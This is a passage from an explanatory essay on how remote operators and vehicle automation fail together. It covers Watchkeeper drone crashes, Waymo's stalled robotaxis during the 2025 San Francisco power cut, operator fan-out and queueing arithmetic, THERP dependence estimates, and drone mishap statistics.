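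The first two landing attempts ended safely. The software allowed 2.8 seconds for the aircraft to go from a possible touchdown to rolling along the runway. When that did not happen in time, the software aborted the landing and the aircraft climbed away. Aborting was the right response, although the software had the wrong height for the aircraft. Both times, the crew saw a caution that read "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", and on the second attempt an "air jump" message also appeared briefly. After discussing the problem with the officer who had authorized the flight, the crew selected "master override", which blocks every automatic abort.

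| Time | Height | What happened | Automation or human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15:45:40 | | Crew selected master override | Human |
| 15:49:46.0 | 362 ft | Altimeters measured the distance to cloud; software began looking for a touchdown | Automation |
| 15:49:47.2 | | Nose dipped; software registered a touchdown, then a bounce | Automation |
| 15:49:48.8 | | Time limit expired, but the override blocked the abort | Both |
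| 15:49:49.5 | 325 ft | Software recorded the aircraft as on the ground | Automation |
| 15:50:25.5 | 136 ft | Software rejected both altimeters but kept the "on ground" record | Automation |
| 15:50:46.6 | About 23 ft | Tail surfaces moved to press the nosewheel onto the runway | Automation |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 ft | Aircraft hit the runway, nose down at 35 degrees | |

Either mistake would probably have been harmless without the other. Without the override, the software would have aborted a third time, and in clear air there would have been no false touchdown for the override to protect from an abort. The mistakes were also linked, because the software's error led the crew to remove the protection against it.

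The crew had 57 seconds to prevent the crash but did not know it. During that time, the software had already recorded the aircraft as "on ground", but the approach still looked normal. Master override still allowed a manual abort, and any abort would have reset the record. Once the nose dropped, the software moved to its rolling stage within 0.8 seconds and then no longer accepted an abort. The "air jump" message, which briefly appeared again after the false bounce on the third approach, meant that the software had already registered a touchdown. It could have warned a crew who knew the landing logic in detail.

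The crew had much more time before selecting the override. Based on the inquiry's figures for fuel load and consumption, the aircraft could have stayed in the air for about seven more hours. The captain felt pressure to land within the crew's duty period but knew that plenty of it remained. The runway slot ended at 16:00, but no other aircraft was due and an extension was likely. Waiting had drawbacks, since clear weather looked unlikely from the forecast and the ground team was out of practice at landings in the dark. But the crew could have used the time to ask for help. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) found no formal attempt to manage the risk of the override, and noted that Royal Air Force Reaper crews routinely consult commanders and the manufacturer in such situations.

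The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes the authority's head as saying that Thales had applied cloud limits at its own test airfield since 2013 but had not told the Army's operators. The aircraft's documents described it as an all-weather system, and its reference cards told crews to switch off one warning in low cloud. A known fault had swapped the functions of two overrides, so the one they selected disabled the abort for flying too close to the ground.

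The inquiry blamed the cloud, the use of the laser readings so early in the approach, and flawed software logic. The simplest design change would have been to compare the laser height with the satellite height before looking for a touchdown. The software already made this comparison later in the approach, which is why it rejected both altimeters at 136 feet. Making the comparison 40 seconds earlier would have prevented the false touchdown at 325 feet.

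It would not have prevented the crash of WK031, another Watchkeeper, a year earlier. According to FlightGlobal, that crew chose master override because they were worried about how the altimeters would perform over a wet runway, and turbulence then triggered a false touchdown detection. The software had rejected the altimeters and was checking for touchdown from 20 meters, as designed. A switch on the main wheels could have prevented both crashes, if engineers had been able to build one that survived rough landing strips.

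A third crash involved the opposite mistake. In June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 landed too far along a runway in Wales, and its computer did not detect that it was on the ground. Near the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing and increased power, and the aircraft climbed away. Forces News reports that the pilot cut the engine at 12 meters, and the aircraft glided across a road and hit a tree 900 meters beyond its intended landing point. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* quotes the official conclusion that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident".

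That conclusion is partly fair, since the aircraft was climbing and might well have landed on another attempt. But an aircraft that lands and then takes off again without a command looks out of control, and a pilot has only seconds to decide whether it is. Training crews to trust automatic aborts would have helped at Boscombe Down and in Wales, but it would be a bad general rule for automation that can be wrong about whether the aircraft is on the ground.

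### Landing without an engine

Crews do better when they know what has failed and still have control. In August 2025, an Air Force MQ-9A Reaper flown by a crew in South Dakota lost engine power during a 19-hour mission in the Middle East. White (2026) summarizes the Air Force's investigation in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*. A damaged wire, which had probably rubbed against something until it shorted, shut down the fuel system. The crew tried twice to restart the engine and kept flying the aircraft for nearly ten minutes without power. The pilot then made a forced landing that buckled the landing gear.

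The investigators concluded that nothing the crew did could have saved the $23 million aircraft. US forces recovered sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest on site. The crew therefore succeeded only in making a controlled landing that left the equipment recoverable, and we cannot know where the aircraft would have come down without them.

The comparison with Nogales is still useful because both crews lost the engine on the same type of aircraft. The Nogales crew misread the problem and cut the link to an aircraft whose engine might have restarted, while the Reaper crew kept control even though their engine could not restart. Electrical power was part of the difference. After the Nogales engine stopped, the aircraft shut down its backup satellite connection to save its battery, and the NTSB later recommended that control systems keep their power when an engine fails.

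A pilot at the airfield can take over even faster. Both engines of a Tekever AR5 drone stopped, probably because of a data error on the aircraft, as it circled near Lydd Airport in southern England. An external pilot took control and landed it without damage, the AAIB reports. The pilot could watch the drone directly instead of working out its position from a screen, and it was already circling beside the runway. If the engines had stopped over the English Channel, where the drone had just been flying, the external pilot would have been too far away to help.

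## When many vehicles need help at once

The pilot at Lydd had one drone to save, but companies and armed forces would like one operator to look after many vehicles, mainly because operators are expensive. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 full-time jobs. A robotaxi company with 3,000 cars and a remote operator for each would need about 12,600 people, so removing the drivers would save nothing. With one operator for every 43 cars, it would need about 300.

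The US Navy has wanted to replace the team of operators for each vehicle with one operator for one or more vehicles, according to AFCEA's *Military Considers the Human Factor in Independent Robots*. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, described a similar Pentagon plan, in which one supervisor with better automation would do the work of two or three people. They had doubts about the plan because control stations were already straining to support one vehicle, and an attempt to have Predator operators control several aircraft had limited success.

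### How many vehicles can one person handle?

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can handle at once. The usual estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to help it. If a drone needs one minute of help after every ten minutes of unattended flight, the operator can help ten others before the first needs attention again, which makes the fan-out eleven.

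This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the operator works every minute, switches between vehicles instantly and never gets two requests at once. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the estimate by counting the time vehicles spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs time to work out what this one is doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In the example, fan-out falls from eleven to six if these delays total one minute, and to three if they total four minutes.

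In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67% when the prediction included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. It fell by 36% even for highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions. The largest delays came from operators losing track of the situation, so a display that shows which drone needs help may increase that number more than one that makes the help itself quicker.

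Operators can direct many more vehicles by giving orders to groups. Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one commander supervised a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots in field exercises. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. Group orders are less useful when each vehicle has stopped at a different place and needs its own instructions.

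### Why averages mislead

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, one drone's need for help did not make the others more likely to need it, but real fleets often run the same software in the same city or the same weather.

Suppose a fleet has 100 vehicles and each needs help once every 100 minutes on average, so about one request arrives per minute. Each request takes an operator two minutes, so four operators can handle two requests a minute and are busy half the time. If the requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about ten seconds.

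Suppose one event makes requests ten times as frequent. Ten requests arrive each minute and the operators can handle only two, so the queue at first grows by eight a minute. The growth then slows because waiting vehicles make no new requests. About half of the fleet has stopped after ten minutes, and the number of stopped vehicles eventually levels off at 80. By then, a vehicle that requests help is stopped for 40 minutes and spends 38 of them waiting for an operator.

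The fleet looked safely staffed before the event because each operator had only 25 vehicles and the simple formula gives a fan-out of 51. But the event cuts neglect time from 100 minutes to ten, which reduces fan-out to six. If this happens for five hours a year, the operators' average workload over the year hardly changes, so the overload can't be predicted from that average. The operators are as fast and attentive as before, but a weakness shared by all the vehicles has overloaded them.

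### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo was running driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. In its first account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but admits that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests caused a backlog, which added to the congestion.

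Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Traffic lights began failing at noon, but requests didn't rise far above normal until about 5 p.m., around sunset. The filing doesn't explain why they rose then. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

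The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours. Some were due to ordinary traffic, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once, although the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

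In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city agencies identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The outage had therefore created a second queue of dispatchers, who were already handling 40% more emergency calls than usual.

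Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Refusing new passengers did not help cars that were already stuck. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which is hard if remote assistants treat each car as a separate problem.

Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car in the way, more than two and a half hours before requests surged, so the backlog doesn't explain every problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's filing doesn't list this as a cause, but extra assistants can't help a car that can't connect to them.

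Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings support that view, since the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But the cars were also designed to ask for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo says it set up these checks out of caution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale. The checks worked for a small fleet in small outages, but in a large outage the requests from a larger fleet overloaded the people answering them.

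### What changed afterwards

Waymo made two changes to address the surge. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert so staff can respond sooner. At a city hearing in March, the company apologized and described further training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

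New state rules followed on 28 April 2026, although the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had been drafting them since 2024. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). They must also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver, and whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. This last requirement should help regulators find shared failures, which a count of stuck cars alone would not reveal.

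Emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A car boxed in by traffic may receive the instruction but be unable to leave. The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, operating area or hours. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

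The California Public Utilities Commission has since let Waymo serve more of the state. In May, its staff asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions, and the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found the reply responsive. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the outage, but the staff ruled that the cars' safety on public roads was a matter for the DMV. The approval therefore does not establish what caused the stoppages or whether the changes would prevent them.

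The next large disruption came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Failed traffic lights were not the cause, so marking a region as blacked out would not have helped. The city's mayor then asked the state for tougher standards. His letter, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety workers had not worked as designed.

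### The ratios in use

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The assistants answer requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice. If all the cars were driving, the assistants could keep up only if each car needed less than about 1.4 minutes of help per hour on average. Two weeks after publishing these figures, Waymo declined to tell the San Francisco hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars.

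Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes the ratio of agents to cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. This is a fair conclusion about an ordinary day, but we can infer little from the ratio about a day when hundreds of cars meet the same problem. A better test would be how often cars request help and how much that rate rises in an emergency. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies how often their assistants intervene, and all seven refused to answer. The office also found no federal standards for remote assistance.

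California's new rules set licensing and training requirements for remote assistants, but neither the DMV's announcement nor the Assembly's overview mentions a minimum number per car. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the rule. In the example above, that ratio would provide 33 operators for 100 vehicles, enough for the tenfold surge. But on a normal day they would be busy only 6% of the time, which risks the boredom described earlier.

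US rules for drones are stricter for now. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under the current rules, Part 107, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Part 107 also bars a pilot from flying more than one drone at a time without a waiver. A company that wants one person to supervise a fleet of delivery drones therefore needs special permission from the FAA.

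A proposed replacement, Part 108, would make flights beyond visual line of sight routine. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, which gave it until 7 December 2026 to issue a final rule. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

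Much of the dispute has been about collisions. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January, and congressional auditors later found gaps in its planning for collision avoidance. Staffing deserves similar attention, because a storm or a loss of satellite navigation could leave a whole fleet of drones needing help at once, and most of them can't stop and wait.

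### Fewer requests or more staff?

These figures compare remedies using the 100-vehicle example. They assume a steady flow of requests and show where the queue settles during the tenfold surge.

| Response | Vehicles stopped | Time stopped per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four operators, no other change | 80 | 40 minutes |
| Eight operators | 60 | 15 minutes |
| Twenty operators | About 17 | About 2 minutes |
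| Four operators, half of the requests removed | 60 | 30 minutes |
| Four operators, nine in ten requests removed | About 2 | About 2 minutes |

Doubling the staff and halving the requests leave the same number of vehicles stopped. The main difference is how far each remedy can go. A single software change, reaching every vehicle at once, may be enough to remove nine in ten requests. Getting the same result by adding staff would take at least 16 more operators, already trained and on duty when the event begins.

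Waymo's blackout marking removes a shared reason for many of the requests, but it also means fewer human checks on the cars' decisions at dark intersections. If the software misjudges some kind of intersection, many cars could make the same mistake on the same evening, and wrongly crossing is more dangerous than wrongly waiting. The human check was imperfect too. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, according to Markey's office. Assistants hurrying through a long queue would probably make more such mistakes.

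More assistants, better hotline training and the 30-second rule only add capacity or use it better. They are still worth having because, unlike a fix for blackouts, they help with problems nobody foresaw. Dealing with urgent requests first would have helped the ambulance, but it doesn't reduce the number of requests. Manual overrides add capacity by giving work to firefighters and police officers when they are busiest. The city and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relied on them too much.

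The surge alert gives staff more time to respond, but it doesn't remove requests or add staff. In the example, about a third of the vehicles would have stopped if service were suspended after five minutes, compared with almost 80% after 55 minutes. Suspending service only works if the vehicles have somewhere to go. Navy researchers considered safe zones where a group of unmanned vehicles could wait, but AFCEA notes that a boat might take much longer than an aircraft to reach one.

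An owner can also take the fleet off the road before the event. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo did this in San Francisco on 23 November 2026, pausing all service ahead of storms. Its cars had caused traffic backups during flooding the week before. Pausing prevents the surge completely, but only when someone sees the event coming. Forecasts make that possible for storms, but not for substation fires or earthquakes. Pausing also takes away the service when some people need it most. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation, told ABC7 that a city still has to get an emergency room technician to the hospital.

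## How often people and automation fail together

The robotaxis in San Francisco overloaded their remote assistants because one event caused many vehicles to request help at once. A single vehicle and its operator can also fail from a shared cause, and the operator then gives much less protection than one would expect from their separate failure rates.

In the earlier example, the automation fails on one flight in 1,000 and the operator misses one failure in 100. That means 10 losses per million flights if these failures are independent, and 1,000 if the operator also fails whenever the automation does. Most real systems probably fall between these two figures, and a designer needs some way to estimate where.

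### Arithmetic for dependent failures

Nuclear engineers have had a method for this since the early 1980s. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a handbook for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task after a failure at the one before. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce its formulas to a single one:

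chance of second failure = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the chance of the second failure on its own, and d is the degree of dependence. In a share d of cases, the first failure makes the second certain, and in the rest it has no effect. The handbook allows five values of d. The table applies them to the example above and to a better operator who misses only one failure in 1,000.

| Dependence | d | Losses per million flights | With an operator ten times better |
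| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Low | 5% | 60 | 51 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 151 | 144 |
| High | 50% | 505 | 501 |
| Complete | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Training that makes the operator ten times less likely to fail removes 90% of the losses if the failures are independent, but only about 14% at low dependence and 1% at high dependence. Even at low dependence, no amount of skill brings losses below 50 per million, because 5% of automation failures cause the operator to fail too, however skilled they are. Reducing d from 5% to 1% would cut losses from 60 to about 20 per million, a larger reduction than the training achieves.

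Analysts use judgment to choose the level of dependence. The NRC's handbook advises them to consider how close the two tasks are in time and place, how related their functions are and how similar the people are, and to choose the higher level when in doubt. It calls complete independence between a worker and the person checking the work "most unusual". In its tax return example, someone who checks a column of figures by adding it from the top again is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom lowers the dependence. A tax firm that receives false but believable records can't find the error.

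A remote operator often can't catch an error by rechecking the display that contains it. If counterfeit satellite signals make the map show the drone in the wrong place, looking at the map again won't help, but a call from someone who can see the aircraft might.

The NRC's newer guidance explains the links between failures instead of only grading them. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes three links between human errors in nuclear plants. A first failure can change the situation in which the second task takes place, the two tasks can rely on the same information or the same understanding of events, and they can compete for staff or equipment. Each link has a counterpart in unmanned systems. An autopilot that hides icing leaves its operator seconds to recover, the Patriot crews judged a threat from the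 same radar that had misidentified it, and the stalled robotaxis needed help from the same few assistants.

The THERP numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a technical basis for the values of d, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades although the handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park's own first estimates come from students starting up a simulated reactor. For the eight pairs of actions they give as examples, d ranges from 20% to 100%, which would mean between 208 and 1,000 losses per million in the example above. But each estimate is based on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the list omits pairs in which nobody failed both actions.

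THERP also deals with two human actions, so applying it to a machine failure followed by a human one goes beyond its purpose. It considers only failures that make others more likely, but a failure can also make another less likely. For example, an engine that stops with a loud alarm may alert an inattentive operator, who then does better than usual.

Strong dependence doesn't always mean high risk, either. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a self-driving car whose driving software is, in some runs, 100 to 1,000 times as likely to fail when the perception software has failed to detect a hazard properly. The effect on total risk was limited because perception failures were rare. The researchers chose these rates rather than measuring them, and both layers were software, but the same reasoning applies to an operator. If automation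 fails on only one flight in a million, even complete dependence leads to one loss per million flights, a tenth of the rate with independent failures in the example above.

### When better automation backfires

The obvious remedy is to make the automation fail less often. Total losses are the failure rate multiplied by the miss rate, so they rise only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If engineers halve the failures in the original example, from 1,000 to 500 per million flights, and the operators, with less to do, miss 3% of them instead of 1%, losses rise from 10 per million flights to 15. If the engineers instead cut failures tenfold, losses rise only if the miss rate passes 10%.

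When better automation makes operators less attentive, they miss more of its failures, but they can't miss more than 100%. An operator who already misses 30% can get at most 3.3 times worse, so automation that fails a quarter as often is certain to reduce losses. Losses are mainly in danger of rising when a modest improvement in the automation makes a very good operator much less attentive. The dispute over degrees of automation leaves it unclear how often that happens to skilled crews.

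The miss rate can also rise when the operators have not changed. Suppose that, of 1,000 failures per million flights, 900 are easy to spot and operators catch them all, while the other 100 are subtle and operators miss 10. If engineers fix the easy 900, the miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, even though operators miss the same 10 failures as before. A manager might mistake this for complacency. The fix removes 90% of the failures but prevents no losses. If having fewer failures to handle then makes operators slightly less attentive, and they miss 15 of the subtle ones, the fleet has more losses than before the fix.

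### Counting causes

*U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps* (Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, 2005) classified the causes of 221 military drone mishaps from 1994 to 2003. Of these, 80 had both human and mechanical causes, 70 had only mechanical causes, and 53 had only human causes. The causes of the other 18 were unknown. People therefore contributed to 133 of the 221 mishaps, or 60%.

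Two years earlier, a Pentagon study of drone reliability had attributed only 17% of failures to people. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies counted. The Pentagon's categories added up to 100%, so the study counted each failure under one cause, even if an engine had failed and the pilot had then mishandled the emergency. Applying that rule to the 2005 figures, and attributing a failure to the machine whenever it contributed, reduces the human share from 60% to 24%. Tvaryanas and colleagues also looked for human causes more widely, using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers supervision and the organization as well as the crew's actions.

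The share of accidents caused by human error also depends on how often everything else fails. The Pentagon's Dyke Weatherington blamed drones' poor reliability on the drive to make them cheaper, in which "we have cut corners", according to Norris in FlightGlobal. A fleet might have 40 accidents from machine faults and 10 from human error in every 100,000 flight hours. Better engines that halved the accidents from machine faults would raise the human share from 20% to 33%, with no change in how many mistakes the crews make.

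Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, reviewed military accidents for the FAA and found human factors in 21% to 67% of them, depending on the aircraft. Some accidents had only a one-sentence record, and he classified the causes partly by his own judgment. The Army and Navy had until recently treated their drones as vehicles, not aircraft, and did not investigate crashes in much detail. In a brief inquiry, investigators can identify a broken propeller more easily than a confusing display, so these figures may understate the share of accidents involving human factors.

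"Mechanical" in these studies also covers much more than automation. Most of the 150 mishaps with a mechanical cause could have involved engines, wiring or airframes, and a worn-out engine is not evidence of whether software is brittle. The 80 joint cases include any mishap in which people and machines failed on the same flight, not only those where people failed to rescue the automation.

### Flights that never reach the record

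The 80 joint cases may look like strong evidence of dependence, but a simple check points the other way. Mechanical causes appeared in 150 of the 221 mishaps and human causes in 133. If they were unrelated, we would expect to find both in 150 × 133 / 221, or about 90. There were 10 fewer than that. (This counts the 18 unknown cases as having neither cause.)

Because the sample contains only mishaps, machine faults and human errors can seem to occur together less often than chance would predict, even if they are independent. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 flights, with a machine fault on 1,000 of them and a serious human error on 1,000. If the two are independent, both occur on about 10 flights. If every fault or error leads to a mishap, there are 1,990 mishaps, of which 10 have both causes. The same check would predict about 500, because the sample leaves out the 98,010 flights with neither.

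Selection can also exaggerate the overlap. The crew or the automation may usually cope with a single failure. If a machine fault or human error alone led to a mishap only 1% of the time on the same flights, but the two together always did, there would be about 30 mishaps, a third of them with both causes. That is close to the 36% in the 2005 study, even though the faults and errors in this example are independent. Strong dependence could produce the same figure, so a table of mishaps isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

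To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare how often crews make mistakes on flights where the automation fails and on flights where it works, including flights that end safely. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) went a little way towards this in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* by including lesser safety incidents among their 95 Predator cases, but crews may never report faults they deal with quickly.

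Accident counts omit near misses, which can involve the same failures as crashes. Williams describes a Coast Guard test of an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, in which control passed to a second station whose fuel switch was apparently in the wrong position. The engine stopped, but the aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart it. Sixteen months after Williams's report appeared, a Predator B crashed near Nogales after its engine also stopped following a transfer with a fuel control in the wrong position.

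If removing any one contributing cause is enough to prevent a mishap, the 2005 figures imply that perfect machinery would have prevented up to 150 of the 221 mishaps, and perfect crews, procedures and supervision up to 133. The two counts overlap because either would have prevented the 80 joint cases. An owner who can't afford to fix the machine may therefore still be able to prevent many of its crashes by improving crews, procedures and supervision, and vice versa.

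### Taking the pilot out of the landing

Automatic landing allows a more direct comparison, because it takes one difficult task away from people and leaves the rest. The US Army's Hunter needed an external pilot, who stood beside the runway and flew the drone with a controller like a hobbyist's. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right on the controller were reversed. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, treats this as one of three characteristic control problems of unmanned aircraft, along with transfers between control stations and automation itself. The smaller Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically. Williams's 2004 figures for the two are:

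| | Hunter | Shadow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents reviewed | 32 | 24 |
| Accidents involving human factors | 15 (47%) | 5 (21%) |
| External pilot's takeoff or landing errors | 10 (31%) | None, as it had no external pilot |
| Failures of the automatic landing system | None, as it had no such system | 6 (25%) |

The human share of accidents was 47% on the Hunter and 21% on the Shadow. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 20 (two-sided Fisher test), which is moderately good evidence that the human share really was lower on the Shadow. The Shadow's design removed the external pilot's errors, but landing system failures made up a quarter of its accidents, not much less than the share of Hunter accidents that involved those pilot errors.

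These are shares of accidents, not accident rates. Without the number of landings, we can't tell whether automatic landing made a crash less likely or only changed its cause. The aircraft also differed in other ways. A Hunter weighed almost five times as much as a Shadow and cost almost four times as much. The Navy's experience suggests there was a lot to gain from automatic landing, since external pilots' landing errors were involved in 46 of 239 accidents with its Pioneer drone.

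The human errors that remained on the Shadow involved unclear authority over the aircraft, poor alarms and displays, and procedures that crews did not follow. In one case, the automatic landing system failed and damaged an aircraft, and the crew commanded its engine to stop. The damaged antenna never received the command, so the command stayed active in the control station. When the same station took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, it sent the command to that aircraft, which crashed too. The crew had skipped items on the transfer checklist, and no display clearly showed that the command was still active.

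That sequence is better evidence of dependence than the 221-mishap table because it shows how one failure led to the next. If the first landing had gone well, no command would have been waiting, and skipping the checklist items would probably have done no harm.

On the Global Hawk, a much larger Air Force drone, the errors arose earlier, during mission planning. The aircraft followed a prepared plan for everything, including takeoff, landing and taxiing. One with a temperature problem landed at an alternate airport, and its crew told it to taxi. They didn't know that a bug in the planning software had set the taxi speed at that point to 155 knots. The aircraft couldn't turn at that speed, so it ran off the runway and its nose gear collapsed. Planners normally took three to five weeks to write and validate such a mission, so the best chance to catch the error had passed before the crew took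 the controls.

### Should designers remove the operator?

If people contribute to 60% of mishaps, removing them from the system altogether looks attractive. The trouble with this argument is that accident records include the crashes that operators cause but not the ones they prevent. An operator reduces the total number of losses only if

automation failure rate × (1 − miss rate) > rate of accidents the operator causes

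In the original example, the automation fails 1,000 times per million flights. An operator who misses 1% of the failures prevents 990 losses. With high dependence, the same operator prevents 495. Dependence therefore affects both how far to trust an operator and whether to keep one. If operators also cause 600 accidents per million flights through their own mistakes, they prevent 390 more losses than they cause in the first case, but cause 105 more than they prevent in the second.

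The case for removing the operator also gets stronger as automation improves. If the automation fails only 100 times per million flights, the operator can prevent at most 100 losses, and must cause fewer than 100 to be useful. For a repetitive task such as landing, an owner can make this comparison by counting failures. The comparison is much harder for events outside the design envelope, because the failure rate is then a guess. A sensible policy would be to remove people from one task at a time, starting with tasks where people often make errors and the software has a long record.

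Someone also has to maintain the vehicle. *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (Panter and Falcone, 2022) describes maintenance work that sailors do and sensors may not. Sailors hear an odd noise from a diesel engine, notice water in the oil before it passes a limit, clear a clogged seawater intake and push a loose circuit card back into place. On a ship with nobody aboard, computers have to monitor the same power and cooling systems they depend on. A clogged intake could overheat the equipment that was supposed to report it, which is another dependent failure.

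Panter and Falcone expect crewed warships to end up servicing the uncrewed ones, which would expose sailors to some of the danger the uncrewed ships were meant to spare them. They argue from engineering principles rather than failure counts, but early experience was consistent with their concerns. The Hudson Institute's Bryan Clark, quoted in Seapower's *Analyst*, said that some Navy drone vessels intended to run on their own for months were lasting "more like a week at a time" before people had to repair, maintain and refuel them. Better engines could extend that, but until they do, removing the crew moves some of the human work, and its errors, to a repair team in another boat.

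### The record since 2003

Later studies of military drones also attributed a large share of accidents to human error. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lieutenant Colonel Robert Herz of the US Air Force attributed 71% of Predator accidents from 2003 to 2006 to human error and said the service had sent pilots to war with "the bare minimum training required". This suggests that decisions made far above the pilots' level contributed to the accidents.

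Oncu, in *An Analysis of Human Causal Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Accidents*, identified 287 causal factors in 68 accidents and classified 65% of them as human. This is a share of factors, while the 60% in the 2005 study is a share of accidents, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In an accident with one broken part, two crew errors and two failures of supervision, 80% of the factors are human. Different people may also classify the same accident report differently.

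The Washington Post found that more than 400 large US military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001, from mechanical breakdowns, human error, bad weather and other causes, according to AVweb's *400 Military Drone Crashes Since 2001*. This larger total is no more useful than the 221 crashes for working out how failures depend on each other, because it also leaves out flights on which a crew recovered from a fault.

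Two accidents with US Navy drone boats in the summer of 2025 show that people and automation also fail together at sea. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel at Channel Islands Harbor in California. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*, an unintended command reportedly made the vessel speed up, which overturned the support boat and left its captain in the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy ended the test early, as DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported.

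A few weeks later, during another test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed as the first drifted.

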